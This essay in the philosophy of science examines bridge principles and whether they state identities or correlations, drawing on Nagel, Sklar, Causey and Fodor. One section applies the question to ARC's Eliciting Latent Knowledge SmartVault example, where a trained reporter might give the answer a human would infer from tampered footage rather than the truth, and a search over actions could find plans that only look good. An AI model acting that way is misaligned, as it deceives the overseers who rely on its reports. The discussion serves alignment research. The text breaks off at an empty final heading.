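# Identity and Correlation in Bridge Principles, and Why Learned Translations Fail on Unfamiliar Cases

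## Bridge principles, and answering questions as translation

A bridge principle, or bridge law, is a statement that links a term in one description of the world to a term in another. The standard example links the temperature of a gas, a term from the science of heat, to the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Kinetic energy, the energy a body has because it moves, is a term from mechanics. Philosophers of science study bridge principles because they appear wherever one science explains the results of another. The topic also has a practical side in artificial intelligence, where people who want to question a system in ordinary language need a way to translate the internal states it uses to predict events into their own words.

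### Nagel's two conditions

Most of the modern discussion goes back to *The Structure of Science* (1961) by Ernest Nagel, a philosopher at Columbia University. Nagel defined reduction as the explanation of a theory, or of a set of experimental laws, by a theory that usually comes from another field. His main example is the reduction of thermodynamics, the science of heat, to statistical mechanics, which treats heat as the motion of very many molecules. Thermodynamics is the reduced theory, the one being explained, and statistical mechanics is the reducing theory, the one that explains it. Nagel took the explanation to be a deduction, so the laws of the reduced theory must follow from the assumptions of the reducing theory.

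Nagel called a reduction homogeneous when the two theories share a vocabulary. His example is the reduction of Galileo's laws of falling bodies to Newton's mechanics, which uses the same concepts for stones and planets. Nagel regarded such reductions as unproblematic, but strictly, only an approximation to Galileo's law follows from Newton's theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* points out, Galileo's law makes the acceleration of a falling body constant, whereas in Newton's theory it varies with the distance from the Earth's centre. Nagel accepted this in 1970 and argued that the auxiliary assumptions of a deduction could include approximations.

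Heterogeneous reductions, in which the reduced theory has terms that the reducing theory lacks, were his real concern. Thermodynamics shares volume, pressure and work with mechanics, but it also has temperature, heat and entropy. The difficulty this creates is one of plain logic. Apart from some trivial exceptions, a valid deduction cannot have a term in its conclusion that is absent from its premises, so premises about the masses and speeds of molecules yield no law about temperature, however many of them there are. (The exceptions do not help. From any statement p, logic permits the conclusion "p or q", where q can be anything at all. Nagel replied that if a law of heat could enter a deduction in that way, so could its denial.)

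He therefore set two formal conditions. Connectability requires additional assumptions, called bridge principles, that relate whatever the missing term signifies to something the reducing theory already has terms for. Derivability requires that all the laws of the reduced theory follow from the reducing theory together with these principles. Derivability entails connectability, but a connection alone does not guarantee a derivation, and much depends on the direction of the connection.

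Suppose the reducing theory contains the law that every event of type B1 causes an event of type B2, and we want to derive the law that every T1 causes a T2. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism* says that plain conditionals are enough as bridges for this derivation, and offers "if something is a B1, it is a T1" and "if something is a B2, it is a T2". These two are not quite enough, because a T1 might occur without any B1, and the law about B1 would then not apply to it. The deduction needs a bridge from T1 to B1 and another from B2 to T2. Nagel similarly noted in a footnote that if the link is an "if and only if", one term can replace the other in any law, but if it runs in only one direction, the replacement fails and the reduction generally fails too.

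### From moving molecules to the gas law

Nagel's worked example is the law that relates the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas. In modern notation it is

pV = NkT

where p is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature counted from absolute zero, and k a fixed number, Boltzmann's constant.

The reducing theory starts from assumptions about molecules. They are very small, perfectly elastic spheres of equal mass, they obey Newton's laws, and they exert forces only when they collide with one another or with the walls. Since nobody can track the molecules one by one, the theory also needs a statistical assumption, which is in effect that no region of the container and no direction of motion is favoured. It then equates the pressure with the average momentum that the molecules transfer to the walls. Nagel gave only the result of the calculation, but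 the usual textbook derivation is short. It starts with a cubic box with sides of length L, and a molecule of mass m that moves towards one wall at speed u.

1. On hitting the wall the molecule reverses its motion in that direction, and so transfers momentum 2mu.
2. It has to travel 2L before it hits the same wall again, which takes a time 2L/u. The average force on the wall is therefore mu²/L.
3. The wall has area L², so one molecule contributes a pressure of mu²/V. For N molecules, p = Nm⟨u²⟩/V, where the angle brackets stand for an average.
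4. Since no direction is favoured, ⟨u²⟩ is a third of ⟨v²⟩, the average square of the full speed. This gives pV = (1/3)Nm⟨v²⟩. The kinetic energy of a molecule is ½mv², so the same result can take the form pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩, with ⟨E⟩ for the mean kinetic energy per molecule.

At this point the mechanics is finished, and the word "temperature" has not appeared. The left-hand side is the same as in the gas law, because pressure and volume mean the same in both theories. The right-hand sides agree only on a further assumption:

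⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT

This is the bridge principle. (Nagel writes it as 2E/3 = kT, with the number of molecules included in E and k.) Substituting it into the mechanical result gives the gas law in one line. Without it, the mechanical result is only an equation about energy, with the same form as the gas law but different content. The bridge principle also lets us translate a thermometer reading into a statement about mechanics. If a gas is at 10 °C, or about 283 kelvin, the mean kinetic energy of a molecule's movement from place to place is about 5.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

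The way the bridge was introduced deserves some suspicion, though. It is exactly the assumption that yields the known law, and any two equations with a common left-hand side would have suggested a similar one. Nagel wrote that if the gas law had been the only consequence of the kinetic theory, the postulate about temperature would have been ad hoc, supported only by the evidence for the gas law itself. He therefore added conditions that are not formal. The assumptions of the reducing theory need independent empirical support, and a worthwhile reduction should also correct or extend the laws it started from.

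The kinetic theory does well on both counts. If we assume that molecules take up space and attract one another, the theory yields van der Waals' law, which describes real gases better than the ideal law does. The theory also ties a constant in the gas law to the number of molecules in a standard volume of gas. Physicists can calculate that number from thermal measurements, from the jittering of small particles in a fluid (Brownian motion) and from the structure of crystals, and the values agree well. The evidence for the bridge therefore goes beyond its fit to the law that prompted it.

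The philosopher Paul Needham disputes this example. He argues that a proper statement of the reducing theory must include all the conditions the derivation needs, and that gas temperature then does not reduce to average molecular kinetic energy. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010) defend the general account in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, maintaining that its alleged difficulties either vanish on inspection or are open philosophical questions rather than refutations. Both sides agree that the gas law cannot be derived without a bridge principle, which is the only point the example is used for here.

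### Meaning, convention or fact

The condition of connectability doesn't specify what kind of statement a bridge principle is. Nagel thought there were only three possibilities: the link might be a matter of what the words mean, a convention, or a factual hypothesis.

If the link were one of meaning, anyone who understood both terms could see by reflection that it holds, as one can see that a bachelor is unmarried. Nagel ruled this out for temperature, since a person who says the milk is at 10 °C is surely not asserting anything about the energies of molecules, and no standard exposition of the kinetic theory tries to establish the link by analysing words. He considered the objection that physicists have since redefined "temperature" to mean molecular energy, so that the gas law needs no extra postulate. He replied that the redefinition changes what the derivation proves. The conclusion has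 the same wording as the gas law, but it no longer concerns temperature in the sense in which the science of heat established that law. To recover the original law, one must add the hypothesis that bodies with a given temperature in the old sense also have it in the new sense, which no definition can guarantee.

The argument that bridge principles are conventions starts from the fact that nobody can measure the mean energy of gas molecules directly. It may seem, then, that a thermometer reading measures that energy only because physicists have decided that it does, and that without some such decision experiments could not test the kinetic theory. Nagel called this kind of link a coordinating definition. It gives a theoretical term experimental significance, and we cannot test it because it is part of what makes testing possible.

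On the factual reading, the bridge is a physical hypothesis that whenever the state described in one vocabulary occurs, so does the state described in the other, and perhaps vice versa. Evidence for each state must then be obtainable separately, at least in principle. Nagel thought this was possible for temperature, because one can calculate the mean energy of the molecules from data that involve no temperature measurements, and then check whether temperature is proportional to it.

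He declined to say in general whether the link to temperature is a convention or a factual claim, since the answer depends on how one sets out the theory. If the link is the kinetic theory's first connection to experiment, it works as a definition. If the theory is already linked to other measurable quantities, such as viscosity and heat flow, the same statement can be tested. He insisted only that the derivation needs a postulate of this kind, and that analyzing its words will not establish its truth.

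His factual option covers more than one claim, however. If two states of affairs always occur together, they may be distinct, or they may be a single state of affairs described in two ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, interpreters of Nagel disagree over which claim he needed. Some have taken bridge principles to state that distinct properties occur together, while others, including Lawrence Sklar, have taken them to state identities. In 1970 Nagel himself allowed for both, describing bridge laws either as identities between properties or as lawful relations between the sets of things to which the terms apply.

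### A machine that answers questions

A bridge can also be needed when no one is trying to reduce a science. The Alignment Research Center studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The main example in its report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many devices that an AI can operate in complicated combinations. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out those whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

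Footage can look good when things have gone badly, since a thief may have replaced the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the lens. To predict such footage correctly, the predictor has to take the fake or the picture into account. It does this with a world model, an internal representation of how its environment works and what state it is in. Christiano and colleagues picture this model as a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probability of each depends on certain others. In such a network, a tampered camera has to show up somewhere among the inferred values, even if the footage doesn't reveal the tampering. They concede that a real system would be far messier. They use the network because it is simple enough to show exactly how a method of questioning the system might fail, and because a method that fails there should not be relied on elsewhere.

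The people in charge want to ask whether the diamond is still in the room. To do this, they need a reporter, the part of the system (or a separate model) that turns internal states into answers in human terms. In the proposal that Christiano and colleagues examine first, the reporter is an additional output branch that shares the predictor's internal computation but outputs answers instead of video.

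A reporter of this kind learns its behaviour through training. Each training example pairs an input with the output the trainers want. Here the input is some footage, an action sequence and a question, and the output is a human evaluator's answer. An automatic procedure compares the reporter's answers with the human ones and gradually adjusts the numbers that govern the reporter's computation until the answers match. The training distribution is the range of cases the examples come from, together with how often each case occurs.

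Human answers are useful as examples only where humans can tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest letting a weak AI operate the vault while the examples are collected. This AI may sometimes try to tamper with the sensors, but only in ways that are extremely obvious to the evaluators. People most want a reporter for the plans of a much stronger AI, which no human can follow. Training directly on those cases wouldn't help, because the evaluators would often give wrong answers. The hope is that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones correctly. Christiano and colleagues call this plausible on its face, then look for ways it could fail.

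An unfamiliar case is one that lies outside the training distribution, or so near its edge that the training examples hardly cover it. Some cases are unfamiliar by accident, as when someone installs a new kind of lock. Others are designed to mislead, as when a thief tries to make the footage look normal. The vault's own search procedure can have a similar effect without a thief, because it selects action sequences by how good the resulting footage looks. If some sequences produce perfect footage even though the pedestal is empty, a thorough search is likely to find them.

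### Why the answers need a bridge

Even if the information is in the world model, the reporter can't simply read it out, because the world model represents it in its own terms and the question is in human ones. Christiano and colleagues give a deliberately simple example. A human thinks of the diamond's location as having a few possible values, such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have one variable for every point (x, y, z) in space, whose value records what is at that point. To answer a question about where the diamond is, a reporter would have to search the points for the diamond, check which of the human options covers that position and give that answer.

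This resembles what the kinetic theory needed. The coordinates of the diamond do not contain the phrase "inside the SmartVault", any more than the speeds of molecules contain the word "temperature", so a rule from outside has to make the connection. The rule also discards much of the detail, since countless positions of the diamond give the same answer, just as countless arrangements of molecules have the same mean energy. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the SmartVault work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

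Real cases could be much worse than the example with coordinates. An ontology mismatch occurs when an AI's world model divides up the world differently from human concepts. The AI might represent only atoms where people think of solid objects, or it might use regularities about whole societies that don't refer to what individuals believe. Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches that are too messy to describe this neatly.

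Language models face this problem too, even though they answer in human language. They learn from text that people wrote, and researchers only partly understand their internal workings. Christiano and colleagues think these models may become harder to understand as they grow more capable. They argue that it would then be less and less clear whether a model's words express what it represents or only predict what a person would say. According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common way to investigate what a model has encoded is to ask it what it thinks. This method assumes that the model's answers express what it represents, which is the point in doubt. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, look instead for patterns in a network's internal activity that track the true state of the world even when its output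 is untrustworthy.

Of Nagel's three possibilities, only a factual claim, which can be false, fits the reporter's bridge. The link cannot be one of meaning, because the internal variables of a trained network have no established use in any language to analyze. A convention would not work either. A developer could decree that a certain pattern of activity counts as "diamond in the room", and the reporter would then be right by definition whenever the pattern occurred, but this would not answer the vault owner's question about the diamond itself. Nagel found the same mistake in the redefinition of "temperature", which keeps the word but changes the subject.

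Moreover, nobody has written this claim down. Nagel made it a preliminary requirement of any reduction that its assumptions be available as explicit statements, though he admitted that working scientists seldom meet this requirement in full. A physicist can at least write down the bridge between temperature and energy and look for independent ways of calculating the energy. The reporter's bridge exists only as a large set of numbers, adjusted until the answers matched on the training examples, and that match is the main evidence for it. The temperature postulate would have had roughly this much support if the gas law had been the kinetic theory's only consequence.

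How much this matters depends on what the numbers represent. A reporter might answer from the variables that represent the diamond itself, or it might answer with what a human would conclude from the footage, and Christiano and colleagues point out that on easy cases nobody could tell which it was doing. The reporter's bridge therefore raises the question that divides interpreters of Nagel, which is whether a bridge principle states that its two terms name one thing or only that two things have been correlated so far.

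## Two readings of a bridge principle: correlation and identity

A bridge principle links a property A from the reduced theory to a property B from the reducing theory. However they read the principle, everyone accepts that whatever has A has B, and that whatever has B has A. Almost everyone also accepts that this cannot be an accident, because a bridge principle has to hold for cases that have not come up yet. If the red cars in a small town happened to be exactly the electric ones, that would give us no reason to expect the next red car to be electric. When A and B apply to exactly the same things as a matter of natural law, they are lawfully coextensive, whether or not they are one property.

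### What each reading claims

On the correlational reading, a bridge principle means that A and B are distinct properties that occur together. On the identity reading, it means that the terms "A" and "B" refer to the same property or thing. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008), a survey by the philosopher Roman Frigg, asks whether bridge laws express constant conjunctions, necessities of nature or identities. Constant conjunction and natural necessity both belong to the correlational reading, as long as the properties are distinct.

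"A is B" entails "something has A if and only if it has B". It is trivially true that something has A if and only if it has A, and if "B" is another name for the same property, we can replace the second "A" with "B". But the biconditional does not entail the identity. A stock example in philosophy is hearts and kidneys. Even if the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys, having a heart is not the same as having kidneys, since a heart pumps blood and kidneys filter it. The two properties would still differ if a law of biology ruled out having one without the other, because hearts and kidneys would still be two kinds of organ.

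The bridge between temperature and energy, ⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT, requires only that its two sides have equal values, not that temperature and energy are the same thing. Similarly, the age of a tree in years may equal the number of rings in its trunk, but an age is not a set of rings. A physicist can therefore accept the equation and use it every day without having an opinion on whether temperature is molecular energy or is only correlated with it.

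The derivation of the gas law does not settle the matter either. Its last step replaces ⟨E⟩ with (3/2)kT, which is legitimate as long as the values are equal. McCauley (1981) remarks in *Hypothetical Identities and Ontological Economizing* that everyone agrees bridge laws and identity statements have comparable logical force in a reduction. Anyone who thinks bridge principles must be identities therefore needs an argument about what a reduction explains or which things it is about.

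### Light waves and electromagnetic waves

Lawrence Sklar gave such an argument in a 1967 article. His example is the reduction of physical optics, the wave theory of light, to James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism. Maxwell calculated that his equations allow waves in the electric and magnetic fields that travel at about 300,000 kilometres per second, very close to the measured speed of visible light. According to the deliberately simplified account in *Geometrodynamics as Functionalism about Time* (2020), it was hard to believe that two independent phenomena would have the same speed, so Maxwell inferred that light consists of these waves.

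The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Sklar's comment that "Light waves are not correlated with electromagnetic waves, for they are electromagnetic waves." An identification of two classes of things, established by evidence, replaces a law of correlation. Radio waves and X-rays are electromagnetic too, so the exact claim is that light waves are the electromagnetic waves in a certain range of wavelengths.

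If light were perfectly correlated with electromagnetic waves but not identical to them, every beam would contain an electromagnetic wave and a separate light wave that always accompanied it. No optical experiment would come out differently, but we would lose an explanation. Physicists can derive from Maxwell's equations that a mirror reflects electromagnetic waves at the angle at which they arrive. If light is an electromagnetic wave, this derivation already covers light. If light only accompanies the electromagnetic wave, we must also assume that light always takes the same path. Maxwell's equations give no reason for that assumption, so we would have deduced the law of reflection without learning why light obeys it.

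The identity can hold even if the older theory was not exactly right. The physicist Arnold Sommerfeld used Maxwell's equations to modify Augustin Fresnel's laws for the amplitudes of reflected and refracted polarised light. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the modified laws give predictions very close to those of physical optics. We can count Sommerfeld's laws as a correction of Fresnel's because both concern the same waves.

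Temperature is a harder case, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend used it in 1962 to attack the idea of identifying terms across theories. Classical thermodynamics defines temperature through Carnot cycles, the cycles of an idealised heat engine, and connects it to a second law that has no exceptions. In statistical mechanics, the second law is only statistical. Feyerabend asked how a term whose meaning depends on the strict theory could be identified with a term from the statistical one. Part of the reply is that an identity requires the two terms to refer to the same thing, not to have the same meaning. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning, but both refer to Venus.

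This does not fully answer the objection, because nothing in statistical mechanics behaves exactly as strict thermodynamics requires temperature to behave. Kenneth Schaffner, a philosopher of science, suggested that bridge principles should connect to a corrected version of the reduced theory, which must be strongly analogous to the original. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this proposal relies heavily on an intuitive notion of strong analogy. The identity may therefore hold between molecular energy and a revised concept of temperature, and whether that counts as an identity with the original property depends on how much revision we allow.

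### Heat and electricity in metals

Metals that conduct heat well generally conduct electricity well too. The Wiedemann-Franz law makes this precise. Glazkov, Ginzburg and Orlov (2017), in *Wiedemann-Franz law demonstration in a student practicum*, write the ratio it concerns as

L = κ/(σT)

where κ is the thermal conductivity of the metal, σ its electrical conductivity and T the absolute temperature. According to the law, L is a universal constant in certain cases. Rosaler (2013), in *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics*, attributes to Sklar the use of this law as an example of a correlation that reduces nothing.

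The example works because the deduction is easy. Suppose that at some temperature one metal conducts heat twice as well as another, and that the law covers both. Since σ = κ/(LT), the first metal must also conduct electricity twice as well. In the same way, a law about how thermal conductivity varies from metal to metal yields a law about how electrical conductivity varies. The law connects the missing term to one already available and the deduction goes through, which satisfies Nagel's formal conditions. Yet nobody would say that the theory of electrical conduction has become a branch of the theory of heat. In Rosaler's account of Sklar's point, the subject matter of one theory has not become part of the other's.

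The same equation can also be written as κ = LσT, which lets us deduce facts about heat conduction from facts about electrical conduction. If deduction were enough for reduction, each theory would reduce to the other. Identities are symmetrical too, so symmetry alone is not the problem. In the case of light, however, one theory covers far more than the other and explains its laws, whereas the two conductivities are both properties of a piece of metal, and neither is more basic.

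The example is stronger evidence against the claim that deduction suffices for reduction than for the claim that reduction requires identities. It shows that a law connecting two vocabularies may not produce a reduction, but an identity is not the only thing missing here. For one thing, we would not expect laws of heat conduction to explain electricity. Nagel could have appealed to his non-formal conditions, but they do not obviously exclude the case, because there is independent evidence for the laws of heat conduction and the link yields new predictions about electrical conductivity.

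The Wiedemann-Franz law raised the question of why thermal and electrical conductivity go together. Physicists found the answer in the electronic theory of metals, which predicts the law, as Glazkov and colleagues note. In the simplest version of that theory, the same electrons carry both charge and heat. Physicists never made a comparable search for what connects light with electromagnetic waves, and on Sklar's view they could not sensibly have done so, because light is electromagnetic waves.

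### Causey's four claims

Robert Causey turned this contrast into a general account of reduction. Causey (1972), in *Uniform microreductions*, and again in the book *Unity of Science* (1977), dealt with cases in which a theory about wholes reduces to a theory about their parts. Each theory sorts the things it covers into kinds. Causey wanted a reduction to account for these kinds as well as for the laws, and he thought we understand why the members of a kind are alike once we have identified it with a kind of thing, or arrangement of things, in the reducing theory. McCauley divides the position into four claims:

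1. A successful reduction of this sort needs identity statements as its connecting principles.
2. These identities need no explanation, in the sense that they are not open to causal explanation even in principle.
3. They do need empirical justification, because they are not true by virtue of what the words mean.
4. The justification comes from the whole framework of a successful reduction.

The argument that identities are needed starts from the purpose of a reduction, which is to explain the reduced theory through the reducing one. Causey wanted more than a derivation. *The Material Mind* reports that he counted facts and laws as things we can know, and said that explanations and theories give us understanding. A true bridge law could therefore add to our knowledge without helping us understand anything.

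The next premise is that a correlation between two distinct things, A and B, is a further fact about the world, beyond the facts about A and the facts about B. Someone who knew every law of molecular motion could still ask whether a certain temperature goes with a certain energy, and why. The answer can't be deduced from the reducing theory alone, because that theory has no term for temperature and the deduction would need another bridge principle. The reduction therefore depends on a fact of the sort we wanted explained, and it is incomplete until someone explains that fact.

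If temperature is molecular energy, on the other hand, there is only one property, so there is no correlation to explain. We can still ask why physicists came to accept the identity, or why the property has two names. McCauley, who criticises much else in Causey's programme, agrees that there is no causal explanation of why two entities are identical.

The worry about the unexplained link persists. *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* (2026) asks which theory a bridge law belongs to. If it belongs to the upper theory, that theory must explain the law but can't do so without the lower one. If it belongs to the lower theory, the same problem arises in reverse. If it belongs to neither, the reduction has an unexplained middle term. The paper proposes solving this with a separate "bridge theory" that specifies what the connection must involve, rather than with an identity. *A Field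 Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* similarly asks in what sense one theory has reduced another if the reduction requires laws that, by definition, the reducing theory does not contain.

### Where the argument can be resisted

Causey assumes that a correlation between distinct properties always needs an explanation, which one can deny. Physics has basic laws that nothing deeper explains, at least at present, and a bridge law might be one of them. Anyone who holds this view must accept an additional basic law for every such bridge and admit that the reducing theory does not explain the reduced theory by itself. So Causey can still conclude that if a reduction is to be complete in his sense, its bridges must be identities. But this conditional gives us no reason to believe that any particular bridge is an identity.

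A sceptic might also say that identities explain no better than correlations do. If temperature is molecular energy, there is only one fact, and it cannot explain itself, so we have only described in the language of heat what we already knew from mechanics. I think the explanation comes from the kinetic theory's account of molecules colliding with the walls, and the identity ensures that the result is about temperature, which is what we asked about.

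The philosopher Terence Horgan took a position between the two readings. In *Supervenient Bridge Laws* (1978), he argued that bridge laws need not reflect identities between properties, but that they are true in every possible world where the reducing theory is true. On this view A and B may be distinct, but the bridge is not an optional addition to the basic physics. This doesn't obviously answer Causey, since one can still ask why the basic physics guarantees that A accompanies B.

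McCauley himself objects that Causey's model fits too few cases. Causey held that most actual reductions meet his strict conditions or nearly do. McCauley replies that, according to some philosophers, few if any of the classic examples satisfy the most rigorous models, and that even the reduction of chemical bonding to atomic theory is full of difficulties. If so, either science contains very few reductions or identities of Causey's kind are not what makes a reduction successful.

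### How evidence supports an identity

An identity needs evidence but no explanation, as Schaffner's example of genes and DNA illustrates. "Genes were not discovered to be DNA via the analysis of meaning," he wrote in 1976, stressing that the identification took difficult empirical research. Once biologists had made it, they didn't also have to explain what connects genes to DNA, because they are the same thing. In Nagel's terms, an identity of this kind is a factual claim, and it can be false.

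It is less clear what the evidence consists of. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker, whom the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz quotes, think the view that heat and molecular kinetic energy are two things is coherent, but that methodological principles show it to be false. As an example of such reasoning, Schwarz says that whoever first realised that the morning star is the evening star probably saw that the identity makes the overall theory simpler. This fits Causey's claim that the support comes from the reduction as a whole.

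David Lewis thought that the theories themselves could sometimes entail the identity. *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020) contrasts his account with the traditional view that bridge laws are separate empirical hypotheses. Applied to light, his account is roughly that optics defines light as whatever plays a certain role, which includes travelling at a certain speed, and Maxwell's theory entails that certain waves play that role. It follows by logic alone that light is those waves. The conclusion depends on how well the role is defined, and speed alone would not be enough, since gravitational influence travels at the same speed and is not light. Causey also proposed a test for telling identities from mere lawful coextensions, but some critics called the test circular.

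### What a correlation leaves undecided

In *Special Sciences*, the philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor (1974) gives a different reason for caring about the distinction, which concerns what a reduction of psychology would prove. Suppose neurologists had a bridge law for every psychological term (for example, that an organism is in pain if and only if its nervous system is in a certain state), and that all the laws of psychology followed from neurology and these bridge laws. Many people would take this as proof that mental events are physical events.

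Fodor pointed out that deducing psychology from neurology would not prove that mental events are physical if the bridge principles were only correlations. The psychological term and the neurological term would then apply, by law, to the same organisms. Someone could accept this and still hold that an organism's being in pain is a nonphysical event that regularly accompanies a physical one. Fodor described this position as a dualism of events or properties, rather than of substances. It posits mental occurrences in addition to physical ones, but not a soul in addition to the body, and no deduction from neurology could count against it.

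For this reason Fodor took bridge laws to express identities between events. For example, every event of an organism's being in pain is the same event as its nervous system's being in the relevant state. This is enough to make mental events physical, but Fodor noted that a single event can involve two properties, so the identity of the events does not guarantee the identity of the properties. We may therefore still ask Causey's question of why the two properties always appear in the same events. The demand for identities also faces the objection that one higher-level property may have many physical realisations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sklar himself later raised this objection about temperature.

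Rosaler tries to keep the appeal of the identity reading without insisting on identity. He considers pairs of models of the same physical system, such as a classical and a quantum model of one particle. A bridge map assigns a position and a momentum to each detailed quantum state, and the reduction succeeds if these values approximately follow the classical laws. Many slightly different quantum states correspond to the same classical state, so Rosaler thinks it is a mistake to call the link an identity. He calls it co-reference, because both descriptions refer to the same condition of the same system, one in more detail. This is more than a correlation, since there is only one condition to describe.

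Rosaler also denies that the bridge is an empirical hypothesis. Once we have specified the two models and assumed that they describe the same system, whether a suitable map exists is a mathematical question. The empirical content lies in that assumption. But he admits that if several different maps met the conditions equally well, there could be a fact about which one picked out the right feature of the system. He chooses not to worry about this until someone produces a concrete case.

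The owner of the SmartVault can't ignore the difference between correlation and identity, because she needs the reporter's "yes" to be about the diamond itself. Like Fodor's neurologist, she could know every correlation and still not know whether the "yes" is about the diamond.

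## Whether evidence can tell an identity from a correlation

Suppose a physicist measures the temperature of a gas, works out the mean kinetic energy of its molecules without using a thermometer, and finds that the two values fit the equation ⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT. She tries other gases at other temperatures, and the values fit every time. Her results support the claim that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy, but they support equally well the claim that the two are distinct properties that always vary together. If "A is B" predicts that something with A will also have B, so does "A always accompanies B".

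In *Explanatory Pluralism and the Heuristic Identity Theory*, McCauley and Bechtel (2001) call this difficulty the correlation objection and discuss it for the mind-brain identity theory, the view that sensations are processes in the brain. Its proponents hold that the scientific evidence for such identities supports only correlations, and that anyone who claims more is guilty of metaphysical presumption. McCauley and Bechtel think the objection is ill-conceived, because scientists justify an identity in the same way as any other hypothesis. But other hypotheses usually have rivals that predict something different, and it isn't obvious that an identity does.

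### How far observation goes

Probability theory makes the difficulty exact. Let I be the claim that A and B are identical, C the claim that a strict law of nature joins two distinct properties, and D the data. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

P(I | D) / P(C | D) = [P(D | I) / P(D | C)] × [P(I) / P(C)]

where P(D | I) is the probability of the data if I is true. The odds between the two claims change only if one of them made the data more probable than the other did. Here both make it certain that A and B go together, so the odds stay where they were. Errors of measurement don't help, since they affect both claims alike, and neither would a thousand more gases.

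However, A and B could be distinct with no strict law joining them, and go together only under the conditions examined so far. Suppose, for illustration, that a scientist starts with even odds between identity and distinctness. If the properties are distinct, she thinks it equally likely that a strict law joins them and that the connection is loose, with an even chance of failing in each new kind of test. If A and B stay together in one such test, her odds on identity rise to 4 to 3. After five tests they are about 1.94 to 1, and no number of tests will take them above 2 to 1. More tests can all but eliminate the loose connection, but they don't change the odds of identity against a strict law, which were 2 to 1 from the start.

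Observation can also refute an identity without refuting the correlation. If A is B, then whatever is true of A is true of B, a principle associated with Leibniz, so a single difference between them refutes the identity. Hearts and kidneys, for example, would still be two kinds of organ if every animal had both. Differences in what people know about A and B don't count, since someone may know that the evening star is bright without knowing that the morning star is, though both are Venus.

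The hard case is therefore a proposed identity that has passed every such comparison, where the only remaining alternative is that an exceptionless law links two distinct properties nobody can tell apart.

### Causey's test

Causey thought that explanation could decide such cases. In a 1972 paper that McCauley quotes, he claimed that once evidence has justified "A if and only if B", the statement is a contingent identity if and only if it does not require explanation. By "contingent" he meant, roughly, that the meanings of the words do not make it true. The test builds on his view that identities cannot be explained causally.

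Asking whether a link needs explaining gives the expected answers in familiar cases. The Wiedemann-Franz law needs an explanation, and the link between light and electromagnetic waves does not. But these answers come easily because physicists already know which of the two is an identity. Someone who doesn't yet know whether temperature is molecular energy doesn't know whether the link between them needs explaining either.

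Causey gave practical advice on this in *Unity of Science* (1977). He expected that after considerable progress in a science, some connecting sentences would still resist all efforts to explain them, and that it would be natural to suppose these were identities. As McCauley notices, this replaces a statement that needs no explanation with one that nobody has managed to explain. The test then depends on a lack of explanation, and no statement can ever finally pass it, because scientists regularly explain things their predecessors thought inexplicable. Before the electronic theory of metals, for example, the link between thermal and electrical conductivity had no good explanation, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that they were one property. Causey admitted in some passages that there is no positively reliable criterion for identities, though McCauley finds that he lost sight of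 this elsewhere.

McCauley reports that Tryg Ager, Jerrold Aronson and Robert Weingard argued in 1974 that the test is either trivial or false. The dilemma might arise from different readings of "explanation". If any answer to a "why" question counts as an explanation, many identities seem to have one, and the test is false. If "requires explanation" only means "concerns two distinct things", the test is true but trivial, since it amounts to the claim that identities are identities. Causey replied in 1976 that he had meant causal explanation. His critics conceded that the test was not false on this reading, and he went on to argue that it was not trivial either.

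The restriction to causal explanation creates a problem, because a link between two distinct properties may have an explanation that isn't causal. For example, a closed figure with straight sides has three sides if and only if it has three angles. Geometry explains this link, but nothing causes it. This isn't a direct counterexample to Causey, because his test applies only to statements with empirical support, but Max Kistler describes a similar empirical case in *The Material Mind*. In his account, a reduction involves discovering a "law of composition", which connects the structure of a complex object with properties that belong only to the whole. (A ruby is red, for example, although none of its elements is.) Scientists have to discover such a law by experience, and more fundamental laws explain it, but it isn't causal. So if the structure and the property of the whole are distinct, the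 link between them can lack a causal explanation without being an identity.

Identities that have explanations also pose a difficulty for the test. Morris (2011), in *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda*, mentions that the philosopher Peter Achinstein offered examples, all of them stated with descriptions. "The colour of the fire engine is the colour of the letter box" would be one, since somebody's choice of paint explains it. The usual reply is that serious theoretical identities use terms that pick out the same thing in every possible situation, as "water" and "H₂O" supposedly do. This reply is reasonable, but it requires knowing what kind of term "temperature" is before applying the test to it.

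### The charge of circularity

Ager, Aronson and Weingard also had a larger complaint, which McCauley thinks Causey neither noticed nor answered. Causey held that a successful reduction needs identities, and also that the success of the reduction justifies them. His critics objected that if a scientist may add an identity to the reducing theory, she can't then use that theory to support the identity.

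McCauley thinks this objection is partly misdirected, because Causey meant his test to distinguish identities from lawful coextensions, not to provide evidence that a particular identity is true. But McCauley adds that such a distinction is only as good as the practical methods it leads to. Since Causey had promised working scientists advice, he still needed to explain how they could justify the identities they propose.

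Scientists often assume a hypothesis, derive a known result from it and count the derivation in its favour, and this is not circular. The problem here is that the derivation works equally well with a correlation in place of the identity. Causey could answer that only the identity makes the derivation an explanation. But someone who doubts that temperature is molecular energy will also doubt that the kinetic theory has explained temperature, so she has no reason to accept the premise that is supposed to persuade her.

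### Identities as research tools

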